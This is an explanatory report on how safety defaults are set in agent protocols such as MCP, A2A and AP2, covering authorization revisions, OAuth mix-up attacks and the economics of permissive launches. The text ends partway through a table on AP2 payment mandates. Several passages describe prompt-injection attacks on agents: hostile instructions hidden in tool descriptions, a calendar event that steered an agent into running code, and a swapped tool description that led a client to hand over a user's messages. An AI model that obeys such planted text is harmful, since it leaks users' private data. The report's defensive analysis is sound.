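# Who sets the safety defaults in agent interoperability protocols

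## Agent protocols and the places where a default is set

An agent protocol is a published set of message rules that an AI agent uses to communicate with tools, data sources or other agents. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The model only reads and writes text, so another program has to look up a forecast, open a file or send a payment. The protocol specifies the format of the messages between them. Any application that follows the rules can then use any tool that follows them, without custom code for each pair.

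The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and in late 2025 announced its donation to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the current revision, reports that developers download the main MCP software libraries close to half a billion times a month. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025, and it is now also a Linux Foundation project.

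Both protocols leave many choices to developers, and many developers never make them. If a developer does nothing about logins, the program will still either answer everyone or refuse strangers. That outcome is a default, and several parties help set it.

### A tool call from question to answer

In MCP, the host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. The host runs one client for each server, and a server is a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy. Its first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build".

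Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York.

1. The client sends the server a message named `tools/list`. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a tool named `get_weather` that needs one input, a location.
2. The host passes the question and the tool descriptions to the model. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York". What it knows about the tool is what the server's author wrote.
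3. The host may stop here and ask the user to allow the call.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the location.
5. The server runs its own code. In the maintainers' beginner tutorial, Model Context Protocol's *Build an MCP server*, that code fetches data from the US National Weather Service. The server sends back a short text (72°F and partly cloudy, in the specification's example) and a flag that marks whether the call failed.
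6. The client hands the text to the model, which writes the answer that the user reads.

The model reaches the server only through the client, so the third step is the natural place for a human check. The server receives a tool name and some arguments, but the message has no field to show whether a person approved the call. The message also includes the client's name, but the client supplies it, so it does not prove the client's identity. Since the July 2026 revision, client and server no longer open a session with a handshake. Each request is independent and must include any proof of identity.

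Client and server can connect in two ways. With standard input and output (stdio), defined on the Model Context Protocol page on transports, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over channels that the operating system gives every program. Ordinarily, only the program that launched the server can write to it, although the server usually runs with all the user's rights. With HTTP, the protocol of the web, the server runs on its own at a network address and takes requests from many clients. A complete request for `get_weather` in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) consists of a few header lines and a short body, and anyone who can reach the address could write and send one. Running an HTTP server on one's own laptop does not fully protect it, because a hostile web page can use DNS rebinding, a trick with domain names,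 to reach it through the user's browser.

A2A covers work that one agent hands to another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and the kinds of credential it accepts. A travel-planning agent that needs a visa check would read the card of an agent with that skill, obtain a credential outside the protocol, and send a message over HTTP. The receiving agent opens a task, can mark it "input-required" if it needs more input, and returns its output as artifacts. The mid-2025 edition of the A2A guidance for enterprises describes agents as typically "opaque", meaning that neither can access the other's memory or tools. The caller can therefore judge the other agent only by its card and output.

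### Identity, permission and tokens

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A server that authenticates callers but skips authorization lets anyone with a login do everything the server supports.

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, a widely used web framework that lets software act for a user without holding the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence. The client first sends its request without a credential. A protected server refuses with the HTTP status code 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server, the system that handles logins and issues tokens. The client opens the user's browser at that system, the user consents, and the browser returns with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client attaches this token to every later request, and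 the MCP server must check that the token is meant for it. Tokens also carry scopes, short labels such as `files:read` that limit what the holder may do. If a request goes beyond those scopes, the server should refuse it with a 403, and the client can then ask the user for more.

The OAuth sequence starts only when the server responds with a 401. If the server never sends one, the client gets its forecast without authorization, and nothing in the exchange indicates that a step was skipped. A local server on stdio doesn't use the OAuth sequence and reads any credentials it needs from settings on the machine.

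### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Technical standards use a few capitalized words to show how binding each requirement is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known to engineers as RFC 2119, defined these words for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows implementers to do otherwise for valid reasons, once they have understood and weighed the full implications. MAY, like OPTIONAL, leaves the choice to the implementer. The front page of the July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopts these definitions only for words in capitals, so a lower-case "must" in the text does not have the same force.

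Bradner wrote that a product with an optional feature must work with products that lack it, except for the feature itself. Where authorization is optional, a client that supports OAuth should therefore be ready to use a server with no login, and the unprotected connection counts as correct. The exception lets a server that requires tokens reject a client that cannot get one. Bradner also warned that most implementers lack the experience that went into a specification, and asked authors to explain the security consequences of ignoring it. A developer is meant to weigh those consequences before departing from a SHOULD, but one who hurriedly copies an example and ships it will probably treat SHOULD and MAY the same way.

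### Specification, shipped and deployed defaults

A default is what happens when nobody makes a choice. It is permissive if the system then allows access or action, and restrictive if the system refuses until someone permits it. The same question, such as whether callers must log in, can have different defaults at different points between the written standard and the running machine.

The specification default is what the standard's text allows without further steps, and the maintainers control it because they decide on changes to that text. The shipped default is what software does as installed. Those who write software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made libraries most developers use to build clients and servers, control much of it. So do the makers of client applications and the directories, the catalogues where users find servers. Sample code is also part of the shipped default, since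 developers copy it. The deployed default is what running systems actually do, and it is controlled by operators, the companies and individuals who run servers.

A protocol's written standard and its deployed default can differ. A strict standard does little if the popular library doesn't implement it, and a library with strict defaults can make up for a loose standard. The US National Security Agency writes in its May 2026 information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that "Many implementations omit authentication entirely", but it gives no count.

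Six choices matter most for safety.

| Choice | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| Caller identity | The server answers anyone who can reach it | The server refuses callers without a valid credential |
| Scope of access | One credential opens every tool | A credential opens only the tools that someone granted |
| Human approval of actions | The client runs the model's tool calls at once | The client waits until a person allows the call |
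| Trust in a tool's description of itself | The client takes the server author's word | The client treats the description as unverified until someone vouches for the server |
| Isolation of tools | The tool runs with all the rights of the user's account | The tool runs in a sandbox without access to files and networks it does not need |
| Logging | Nobody records calls | The system records who called which tool, and with what inputs |

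Trust in tool descriptions is the least familiar of these to people who know ordinary web security. A language model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a hostile author can put instructions to the model in a description. A conventional program doesn't have this problem because it does not act on the documentation of the services it calls.

Different sides of the connection also control different choices. The server is responsible for checking identity and scope. The client handles approval and decides whether to trust descriptions, and a server operator cannot know how the client did either. Isolation depends on whoever starts the tool, and either side can keep a log.

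### One weather server, layer by layer

The NSA describes a hypothetical case in which several of these defaults go wrong together. A developer puts a trivial server online, without restrictions, to provide weather information for a location. Someone later repurposes it to handle sensitive data, such as information about the people or assets at that location. The agency lists the case under misconfiguration and poor implementation, which places the fault with the developer, though with some plausible details added, the case requires surprisingly little carelessness.

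At first the server runs over stdio on the developer's own machine, as in the maintainers' tutorial. It has no login and hardly needs one, because the data are public and only the host application can reach it. When colleagues want to use it, the developer moves it to HTTP. This can be a small edit, because the tutorial's Python code sets the connection type with a single argument in the line that starts the server. The server loses the protection of running as a private subprocess, and nothing replaces it. Nobody objects, since the forecasts are still public. Some months later another developer adds a tool that lists which employees are at a given site, using the same server because it already handles locations and everyone's application already connects to it. The address stays the same, there is still no login, and the new tool appears in the next reply to `tools/list`.

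The maintainers leave authorization optional, although the Model Context Protocol page on tools lists "proper access controls" among the things servers MUST implement, without defining "proper". They could have required a credential for every server that listens on a network, with a named exception for public data. SDK authors could then have built that rule into their tools and security reviewers could have cited it, though the rule by itself would not have changed the developer's code.

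SDK authors were best placed to prevent the mistake. Their code can detect whether a server is starting on stdio or on a network address. They could have made the server refuse to start on a network address until the developer either set up a login or added an explicit setting such as "allow anonymous callers". Adding that setting would take someone who runs a public forecast service about a minute. It would also have stayed in the code, where the second developer could see it when the employee tool was added.

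A login alone would have solved only part of the problem, because the credential colleagues used for forecasts would also have given them access to the employee list. The specification permits a server to show each caller only the tools their scopes allow. An SDK could go further and hide every new tool until someone assigns it a scope.

Client makers could have made their applications refuse remote servers that require no credential, or warn users about them. The applications could also have compared each new tool list with the one the user first accepted, and asked for approval again when a tool was added. The NSA reports that a trusted server's capabilities can often change without fresh approval. None of these measures would have stopped an intruder, who can send HTTP requests without an AI application. But refusing connections would put pressure on the server's operator, who would have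 to add a login once colleagues' applications stopped connecting. Directories could exert the same pressure by declining to list servers without a login, but a company's internal weather server would probably never be in a directory.

That leaves the operator, the only party who could know that the data behind the server had changed. An operator can put all servers behind a gateway, a program that inspects traffic and forwards only what a policy allows. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* lists "Fail closed by default" as a design principle, meaning that every component must deny a request when an error occurs. Since July 2026 the tool's name travels in an HTTP header, so a gateway can let everyone call `get_weather` and reserve the employee tool for a few people without reading the message body. This works only if the server rejects requests in which the header and body name different tools.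 An operator who only wants to let an AI application reach an internal server may not need a public address, because Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* includes a research preview of tunnels that connect Claude models to servers inside a private network.

Operators who have done none of this can still follow the NSA's advice and regularly scan their networks for MCP servers that accept requests without a login. A scan would find the weather server only after it was running, and unless someone had turned on logging, the operator would have little chance of learning who had looked up the employees.

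## What MCP and A2A require and what they leave optional

MCP's maintainers have published five dated revisions of its specification. Each revision after the first tightened the rules for remote servers that require credentials from callers, but none makes remote servers require them. A2A also lets whoever writes an agent's card decide whether callers need a credential.

The official MCP text is on the project's website. Other sites host copies, and old revisions stay online, so a quotation from "the MCP specification" may come from rules that the maintainers have since replaced.

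### MCP's access rules in five revisions

When MCP launched in November 2024, it had no authorization framework. It left authentication entirely to server developers (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol maintainers added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates the older OAuth rules. The framework requires clients to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the authorization code that the browser carries back to the client after login. The client makes up a secret, sends only a scrambled form of it when the login starts, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code for a token, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it. The same revision recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register automatically with an authorization server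 it has never dealt with and receive an identifier. The maintainers reasoned that clients cannot know every server in advance and that manual registration puts users off.

MCP's June 2025 revision tied each token to one server. Suppose a user connects an AI application to a company's document server and also to a hostile server. If the hostile server names the company's authorization server as its own, the client may get a company token and send it to the attacker, who can then use it on the document server. The client must now state which server the token is for, and every MCP server must reject tokens issued for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that this binding works only when the authorization server supports it. Clients must name the target server even when the authorization server lacks that support, so that it can start using the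 information at any time.

In November 2025 the MCP maintainers recommended that clients identify themselves with a Client ID Metadata Document, and reduced Dynamic Client Registration from a SHOULD to a MAY. The client's identifier becomes a web address where its developer publishes a short file with the client's name and the addresses to which a login may return. The authorization server fetches the file and checks each login request against it. The MCP text presents this mainly as a convenience for clients and servers with no earlier relationship, but it also makes impersonation harder. An impostor can copy a well-known application's name but would have to control its domain to change the file. Desktop applications remain exposed to impersonation because their logins return to an address on the user's own machine, which another program there can also use. The method also creates a new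 risk, because the authorization server now fetches an address supplied by a stranger, who might point it at a private administration page.

The latest MCP revision, from July 2026, formally deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, which will keep working for at least another year. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists a rule that binds a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Without this rule, if an MCP server switched to a different authorization server, a client that didn't check for the change would send its old credentials to the new one. The most elaborate change in the July revision is a check on who sent a login response.

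### The issuer check, a default tightened in stages

The check answers what OAuth specialists call a mix-up attack, which goes roughly like this:

1. A user connects a client to a hostile MCP server. That server names an authorization server run by the attacker, and the client puts it on record.
2. The client opens the browser at the attacker's authorization server, which forwards it to an honest one, perhaps that of the user's employer.
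3. The user sees a familiar login page and consents. The honest server returns the browser to the client with an authorization code.
4. The client still has the attacker's server on record and sends the code there, together with the PKCE secret. The attacker redeems both at the honest server.

PKCE doesn't help here because the client itself reveals the secret. To fix this, the honest server includes its own name in the response as the issuer (`iss`) parameter. The client compares that name with the one on record and stops if they differ.

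Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, considered the other standard remedy, a separate return address for each authorization server. A Client ID Metadata Document is a fixed file, though, and cannot list an address for every server a client might meet. Lauber also had to allow for authorization servers that do not yet send the parameter. The proposal therefore put a MUST on clients, to check the issuer if it is there, and only a SHOULD on authorization servers, to send it. The maintainers adopted it with these four cases:

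| Authorization server advertises that it sends the issuer | Issuer in the response | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compare it with the name on record |
| Yes | Absent | Reject the response |
| No | Present | Compare it with the name on record |
| No | Absent | Proceed |

In the attack above, the client reads the attacker's advertisement, and an attacker has no reason to advertise the parameter, so only the last two rows apply. If the honest server sends its name, the comparison fails and the attack stops; otherwise, the client proceeds and gives away the code. The user's protection therefore depends on the honest authorization server sending its name, which the specification only recommends. The second row covers a different attack. Once a server has advertised the parameter, nobody can force a downgrade by removing it from a response.

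Row four is the permissive default, which the maintainers have arranged to apply in fewer cases over time. Each authorization server that starts to advertise the parameter moves its own users from "proceed" to "reject", without waiting for anyone else. According to the current Model Context Protocol text, a future revision is expected to turn the SHOULD into a MUST, but no date is given. Lauber warned that some applications do not pass the parameter from the browser to their MCP library, so their logins will fail at any server that advertises it until developers fix the applications.

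### Why a server that checks no one still conforms

The Model Context Protocol specification has included the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" since March 2025, through the June 2025 revision and the two after it. The next words are "When supported", so every requirement described so far applies only to implementations that support authorization.

Developers can avoid the mandatory authorization requirements in two ways. They may choose not to support authorization at all. If they do support it and the server uses HTTP, they SHOULD follow the OAuth framework, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also lets clients and servers agree on a custom method. Only developers who adopt the framework must publish a document naming the authorization server, check whom each token is for, and answer an invalid token with a 401.

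Other pages of the specification are somewhat stricter. The *Overview* recommends the framework for HTTP servers without calling it optional, and the Model Context Protocol page on HTTP connections recommends "proper authentication for all connections". By Bradner's definitions, a developer can therefore skip the login on a remote server freely under one page but needs a considered reason under another. In practice the difference is small, because nobody outside the project can tell whether the developer weighed the decision.

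Take a remote server that answers everyone and compare it with the July 2026 rules.

| Rule | Force | The open server |
|---|---|---|
| Support the base protocol, versioning and message patterns | MUST | Complies |
| Reject requests with an invalid Origin header | MUST | Complies |
| Authenticate all connections | SHOULD | Departs from it, as the word allows |
| Use the OAuth framework | OPTIONAL | Leaves it out |
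| Implement "proper access controls" for tools | MUST | Complies, if "proper" can mean none |

Browsers attach an Origin header to show which website a request came from, so checking it stops a hostile web page from reaching a server through its visitor's browser. The check does little to stop other unauthorized clients, because the rule applies only when the header is present and invalid, and a script running outside a browser can omit it.

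The last row is the best argument that an open server breaks the rules. A reviewer could reasonably hold that open access to staff records is never "proper". But the Model Context Protocol page on tools doesn't define that word, and it includes advice for "unauthenticated servers", so the maintainers evidently expect such servers to exist. Since July 2026, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a reference string called a handle. Without a login, anyone who holds the handle can use the basket, so the maintainers advise long random handles that expire.

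MCP's maintainers can write stricter rules. MCP tools describe their inputs in a schema, which may point to further definitions at a network address. If a client fetched those automatically, a hostile server could steer it into contacting private machines. The *Overview* lets developers offer automatic fetching only as an option, which MUST be off by default. The maintainers could apply the same kind of rule to anonymous access to remote servers.

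MCP's authorization framework is still optional after the July revision, and OAuth 2.1 and PKCE have been compulsory since March 2025 for anyone who uses it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* counts six refinements in the July revision, none of them a fundamentally new concept. Some earlier coverage suggested a bigger change. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the network security company Akamai, described a forced move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) relayed that research in June, reporting that the coming version "mandates OAuth 2.1". Both pieces predate the final text, which supports only the narrower claim that a server that adopts the framework cannot use the weaker login methods OAuth 2.1 dropped.

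Dhamsania makes the opposite mistake, writing that MCP never standardized how callers prove who they are. MCP has had a standard method for more than a year and a half, but servers don't have to use it.

### Approval, annotations and scope

The other safety choices follow a similar pattern, with one partial exception.

The MCP page on tools says "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. Clients SHOULD also ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show a tool's inputs before sending them, so the user can notice any private data they contain. But the maintainers explicitly leave the design of the interaction to each application. A client can ignore several of these recommendations and run every call immediately without violating any requirement.

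The maintainers have offered a weak reason for choosing SHOULD over MUST. The NSA quotes their 2025 documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This is true in that a server cannot tell from a message whether anyone approved it. But standards often contain obligations that reviewers, rather than the protocol, have to check. Under MCP, for example, clients MUST treat a tool's description of its own behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server, though no message can prove that they did so.

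A server can also respond to a call by requesting input, such as the user's confirmation that some records should be deleted, and act only when the client repeats the call with an answer. If the client has not declared that it can put such questions to users, the server must refuse the call with an error. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this for deletions and for actions that cost money, according to its head of product in the Model Context Protocol release post. The server still cannot verify that a person gave the answer.

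The partial exception is tool annotations, which are labels a server can attach to a tool to describe its effects. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the maintainers, gives the values that apply when a server's author supplies none. The tool is then presumed able to change things, possibly destructive, unsafe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. As written, this default is cautious. It also fits the rule on trust, because a hostile author gains by labelling a dangerous tool as harmless, and a client that disregards labels from unknown servers falls back on the cautious values.

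However, presuming that a tool is destructive has an effect only if the client then prompts the user or refuses the call, which no rule requires. The maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they honor the defaults. Most clients also treat installing a server as proof of trust, so the rule about untrusted labels rarely applies. In the Model Context Protocol reference for its C# library, the "destructive" label can be true, false or unset, and unset is defined as true. A programmer who forgets this and tests only for "true" will treat an unlabelled tool as safe.

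When the labels were first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how a client would use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let the client decide how much weight to give it.

Labels on single tools also don't capture dangers that come from combining tools. The post describes an attack in which researchers put instructions in a calendar event. An agent read the event through a calendar server and could then carry out the instructions with a code-execution tool. The writer Simon Willison calls the general pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, some meant to let a client detect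 when a session has all three.

Clients SHOULD request only the permissions they need, but if a server does not state which permissions a call requires, the client by default requests every scope the server lists. The maintainers intend that list to be a minimal set. If the server's author lists every scope instead, the client gets a single token that gives access to every tool.

### What the NSA found left to implementers

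The NSA's information sheet of May 2026 mostly lists such gaps. Beyond the missing logins, the agency found that MCP does not define how to link a session to an identity. The protocol gives client and server no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, so even a server that requires a login may not distinguish someone allowed to read records from someone allowed to delete them. MCP relies on the encrypted connection to protect messages and cannot itself detect whether one has been altered. It has no way to isolate one task's data from another's. Its guidance on logs is basic, and many implementations keep none or record only minimal operational data.

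Two MCP cases suggest that a mandatory login would have made little difference. With GitHub's MCP server, users granted blanket access to their public and private repositories, and a compromised tool could copy private content into a public place. Every party had a valid credential, and the remedy would have been narrower access scopes. In a demonstration with WhatsApp, researchers connected one client to a trusted messaging server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then after the second use replaced it with one that manipulated the client into handing over the user's messages. A login would not have prevented this, since the user had connected both servers on purpose. Attacks specific to language models mostly exploit defaults other than authentication.

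The agency overstates its case when it writes that the core specification mandates nothing about the life cycle of tokens. The November 2025 text, then current, required authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that renew access, for clients that cannot store a secret securely. But it only recommends short lifetimes for access tokens, so the agency's broader complaint stands.

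The July revision has since made another of the NSA's concerns outdated by removing protocol sessions, and with them the session identifiers that an attacker could steal. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that servers now often give the client a record of unfinished work instead and accept it back with the next request. If a server does not check this record, callers can alter it. The maintainers warn developers to verify the record but prescribe no method. The NSA's overall judgment, that security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", fits the July text about as well as it fitted the previous one.

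### A2A 1.0

The security rules of A2A 1.0 start out stricter. Agents in production must use HTTPS or equivalent encryption, and a server must authenticate incoming requests according to the requirements it declares in its Agent Card.

The second duty applies only if the agent's card lists security schemes, such as an API key or OAuth, and that part of the card is optional. An agent whose card lists none can answer anyone and still conform. So A2A also has a conditional MUST, and the agent's developer writes the file that determines whether it applies.

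An A2A agent's card publicly declares whether the agent requires a credential, so a calling agent, a directory or a company's security team can reject agents that don't require one before sending them any work. An MCP client usually learns that a server is open only by sending a request and not getting a 401. A card can be inaccurate, but an agent that declares a login and then fails to check it breaks A2A's rules. This gives a reviewer something definite to test, which the MCP text does not provide for an open server.

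Card signatures are optional too. A signature lets the caller verify that a card comes from its claimed publisher and that nobody has changed it. Fetching the card over HTTPS from the agent's own domain already gives much of that assurance. HTTPS gives much less when the card comes from a catalogue or passes through another agent, because whoever controls that intermediary could replace the agent's address with their own or delete the login requirement. They could also delete the signature, and a caller that accepts unsigned cards could not tell, so signatures protect only callers that require them. MCP's issuer check addresses the same weakness by letting a server advertise that it will send the issuer parameter.

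The two protocols also carry somewhat different risks. An MCP server receives the arguments of a call, while an A2A agent may receive a whole task and the background needed to do it, and the caller cannot inspect what the agent does with that material. Impersonation therefore tends to do the caller more harm in A2A. In MCP, the more pressing risk is often that a local server runs on the user's own machine with the user's permissions.

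### Local servers and public data

Defenders of the optional rule reasonably reply that a local server doesn't need OAuth and that public data doesn't need a login.

The first part is right for servers on stdio, where a browser login would add work without excluding anyone, and the maintainers advise against OAuth there. The argument does not apply to a server on a laptop that listens on HTTP, because other programs can reach it. The NSA cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test their servers. Until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, the tool accepted unverified inputs, and attackers could run code through it by sending crafted messages. "Internal" also does not mean "local". Dhamsania reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions even for MCP traffic that stays inside the company.

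The second part holds for a server that only reads data, gives every caller the same answer and provides access to nothing else, such as one for weather forecasts or a library catalogue. Requiring a login there would exclude legitimate users without protecting any secret, although the operator would still have to limit request rates. The argument weakens once the server uses its owner's paid account to fetch the data, and it fails when someone adds a tool that writes data or returns private records, as happened to the weather server.

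Both parts justify exceptions to a login rule for remote servers, but they don't justify having no rule. The rule would not have to require OAuth, so companies that rely on API keys or a gateway could keep them.

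## Why new protocols start with permissive defaults

MCP launched without access rules, and its maintainers still leave them optional for remote servers, probably for economic reasons. The people who choose a protocol's defaults gain a great deal from fast adoption and usually bear little of the harm that an open server leads to. The exceptions for local servers and public data don't explain either decision.

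### Who can prevent the harm and who pays for it

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how countries handled fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, so higher spending cannot explain their better results, though the banks probably differed in other ways too. Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

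An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a decision. Anderson used the economist Hal Varian's example of computer users who might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks where the attack traffic originates, because they can press their users to install protection.

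The weather server from the first section has the same problem. Its developer avoided the work of adding a login, and employees who had no part in that decision bore the consequences.

Customers often can't tell which developers are careful, so they can't reward them. Anderson explained this problem using George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000 at first, but owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the price drops to $1,000. Users of an MCP server can see a login page, but not whether the server checks who each token is for or limits what each caller may do. Developers who add those checks will therefore struggle to charge for them.

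### A developer's choice in numbers

Suppose a developer is about to put a server online and has to decide whether to add access control. Every figure here is illustrative.

- *C*, the cost of adding access control, is $4,000.
- *p*, the chance of an incident that access control would have prevented, is 5% over the server's life.
- *H*, the total harm from such an incident, is $400,000.
- *s*, the share of that harm that falls on the developer, is 10%.
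- *V*, the server's value to the developer, is $50,000.
- *g*, the share of that value that comes through one large client application, is 20%.

The expected harm is *pH*, or $20,000, of which the developer bears $2,000.

| Situation | Access control pays if | With these numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone's losses | *C* < *pH* | $4,000 < $20,000 | Worth adding |
| Developer alone, at launch | *C* < *spH* | $4,000 > $2,000 | Developer ships an open server |
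| The large client refuses open servers | *C* < *spH* + *gV* | $4,000 < $12,000 | Developer adds access control |

Launching without access control is rational for the developer, even though access control would prevent harm worth five times its cost. The developer's choice would change if they bore more than 20% of that harm, or if a good library cut the cost of the work to less than $2,000. It would also change if the refusing client accounted for more than 4% of the server's value, so the client could change the decision without dominating the market.

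The model assumes that the developer knows *H* and that *H* does not change. On the weather server, *H* was close to zero until the employee tool raised it sharply, and nothing prompted anyone to redo the calculation.

### Why maintainers favor easy building

A protocol's maintainers have reason to release early. A protocol becomes more useful to each participant as others join, which economists call a network effect. Anderson combined this with two other features of information technology. The first copy is expensive to produce while later ones are nearly free, and switching products is costly for users. Markets with all three features tend to end up with one dominant product, so an early lead is valuable. This makes the attitude Anderson summarized as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" rational.

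The winner also has to attract the developers of complementary products, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson's example was Windows NT, whose access controls often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator rights. For MCP, the complementary products are servers. The maintainers' emphasis on making servers easy to build fits Anderson's account but doesn't prove their motive. A small team might also have postponed authorization because it takes a long time to design.

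Evidence from older protocols suggests that starting with permissive defaults often works. In RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared case studies for the Internet Architecture Board and found that the most important factors at the start were meeting a real need and letting early adopters benefit before everyone else joined. Security did not seem to matter for initial success, because attackers often take an interest only once a protocol is widespread enough to be a useful target. The early web succeeded even though it had no way to keep credit card numbers confidential and its basic login sent passwords unencrypted.

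Security becomes more important once a protocol outgrows its original purpose or scale, a stage Thaler and Aboba call "wild" success. A flawed protocol can survive that stage if its designers left room for repairs. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, was badly designed and could not be extended, but the Wi-Fi standard was flexible enough for engineers to replace it. Security flaws tend to be "deadly" when a protocol leaves little room for change, as with some early multiplayer games that failed because players could cheat too easily.

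MCP can probably survive its early gaps, because it can be extended and its maintainers have revised it four times. But the same RFC advises anyone revising a successful protocol to focus on the factors behind wild success, which include dealing with threats. Developers now use MCP so widely that it is well past the stage at which security can wait.

### Why tightening later costs more

By the time maintainers want a stricter rule, other people's software depends on the loose one. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017, RFC 8170) describes two ways to make an incompatible change. On a "flag day" everyone switches at once, which becomes impractical or impossible when many organizations are involved. The alternative is to run the old and new mechanisms side by side for a while, which means maintaining both. The longer they overlap, the more new installations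 use the old mechanism and the harder it becomes to remove.

The developer in the model faces this on a small scale. Suppose the open server has run for a year, and clients that can't log in now bring in 10% of its value, or $5,000 (*L*). The test becomes *C* + *L* < *spH* + *gV*, or $9,000 < $12,000, so the large client's refusal still changes the developer's mind. But a client would now have to account for more than 14% of the server's value to do that, up from 4% at launch.

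A client maker that blocks open servers before its competitors do also takes a risk, because its users lose tools that still work elsewhere and some will switch. Thaler notes that competitors who could lose customers to each other have an economic reason to delay, and suggests that an outside body coordinate them. The Internet Society did this for World IPv6 Launch, when companies turned on the newer internet addressing system in the same period. A company with enough users can act with less help, as mailbox providers and browser makers later did.

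Running both mechanisms also weakens the new one. An attacker can choose the weaker mechanism, or force a downgrade by pretending not to support the stronger one. So a server operator who adds a login but keeps an anonymous address open for old clients has protected very little, unless that address offers only public data.

### The case for a permissive launch

Defenders of permissive launches can accept all of this and still argue that a strict launch would be worse, because a strict protocol can't protect anyone if nobody adopts it.

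Thaler and Aboba's best example is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. One rival required a Kerberos server, which manages logins centrally. Another, IPsec, required either a public key infrastructure to vouch for each machine or keys shared in advance. SSH let users accept an unfamiliar server's key the first time they connected, which Thaler and Aboba call a "leap of faith". Experts criticized this at first, and version 1 was vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks. Users liked it anyway, because each organization could adopt SSH without building anything else first. Stricter rules might well have left many users with no encryption.

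A compulsory login would also shut out small projects. In the model, a developer who values a server at $3,000 would build it under an open rule but not under one that adds $4,000 in costs. Some of these developers would give up. Others would connect their tools to an AI model with custom code, to which later revisions of the protocol would not apply.

Third, defenders argue that early designers don't know which protections they will need. Thaler cites SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its designers included a "security" field without adequately understanding how anyone would use it, which caused problems later. MCP's maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration sixteen months after recommending it, and they would have had more to undo if they had made it compulsory. A compulsory login would also have done little against hostile tool descriptions.

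These arguments are strong against requiring a particular mechanism at launch, but much weaker against a default that only makes the developer choose between a login and open access, because such a default doesn't require the designers to predict which login method will last.

RFC 5218 is weaker support for permissive defaults than it seems. Thaler and Aboba chose its case studies to illustrate their conclusions, and they found that security made little difference at launch, not that it did damage. They compare two protocols for controlling network logins, TACACS+ and RADIUS. TACACS+ had better security but lost, which they attribute to RADIUS having open code, specifications and maintenance earlier. The infrastructure that SSH's rivals required hurt them. MCP would probably have lost few developers with a restrictive default that needed no outside infrastructure, though no experiment has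 tested this.

### Agent payments as a test

If protocols start with permissive defaults because the losses fall on outsiders, a payment protocol should be stricter, since somebody has to absorb every fraudulent charge. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as an extension for A2A and MCP. The first version of AP2 described a "crisis of trust" in which merchants would face unacceptable fraud and banks might hesitate to approve purchases by agents.

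AP2's current text, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires several signed approvals, called mandates, that record what an agent may buy or pay. A user who is present approves the exact purchase, while a user who is away approves limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent then signs for a particular purchase within those limits.

| Signed record | Who signs | What must happen |
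|---|---|---|
| Checkout, with the contents of the order | Merchant | The merchant supplies it to the shopping agent |
| Checkout Mandate | User, or agent within approved limits | The merchant verifies it before completing the sale |
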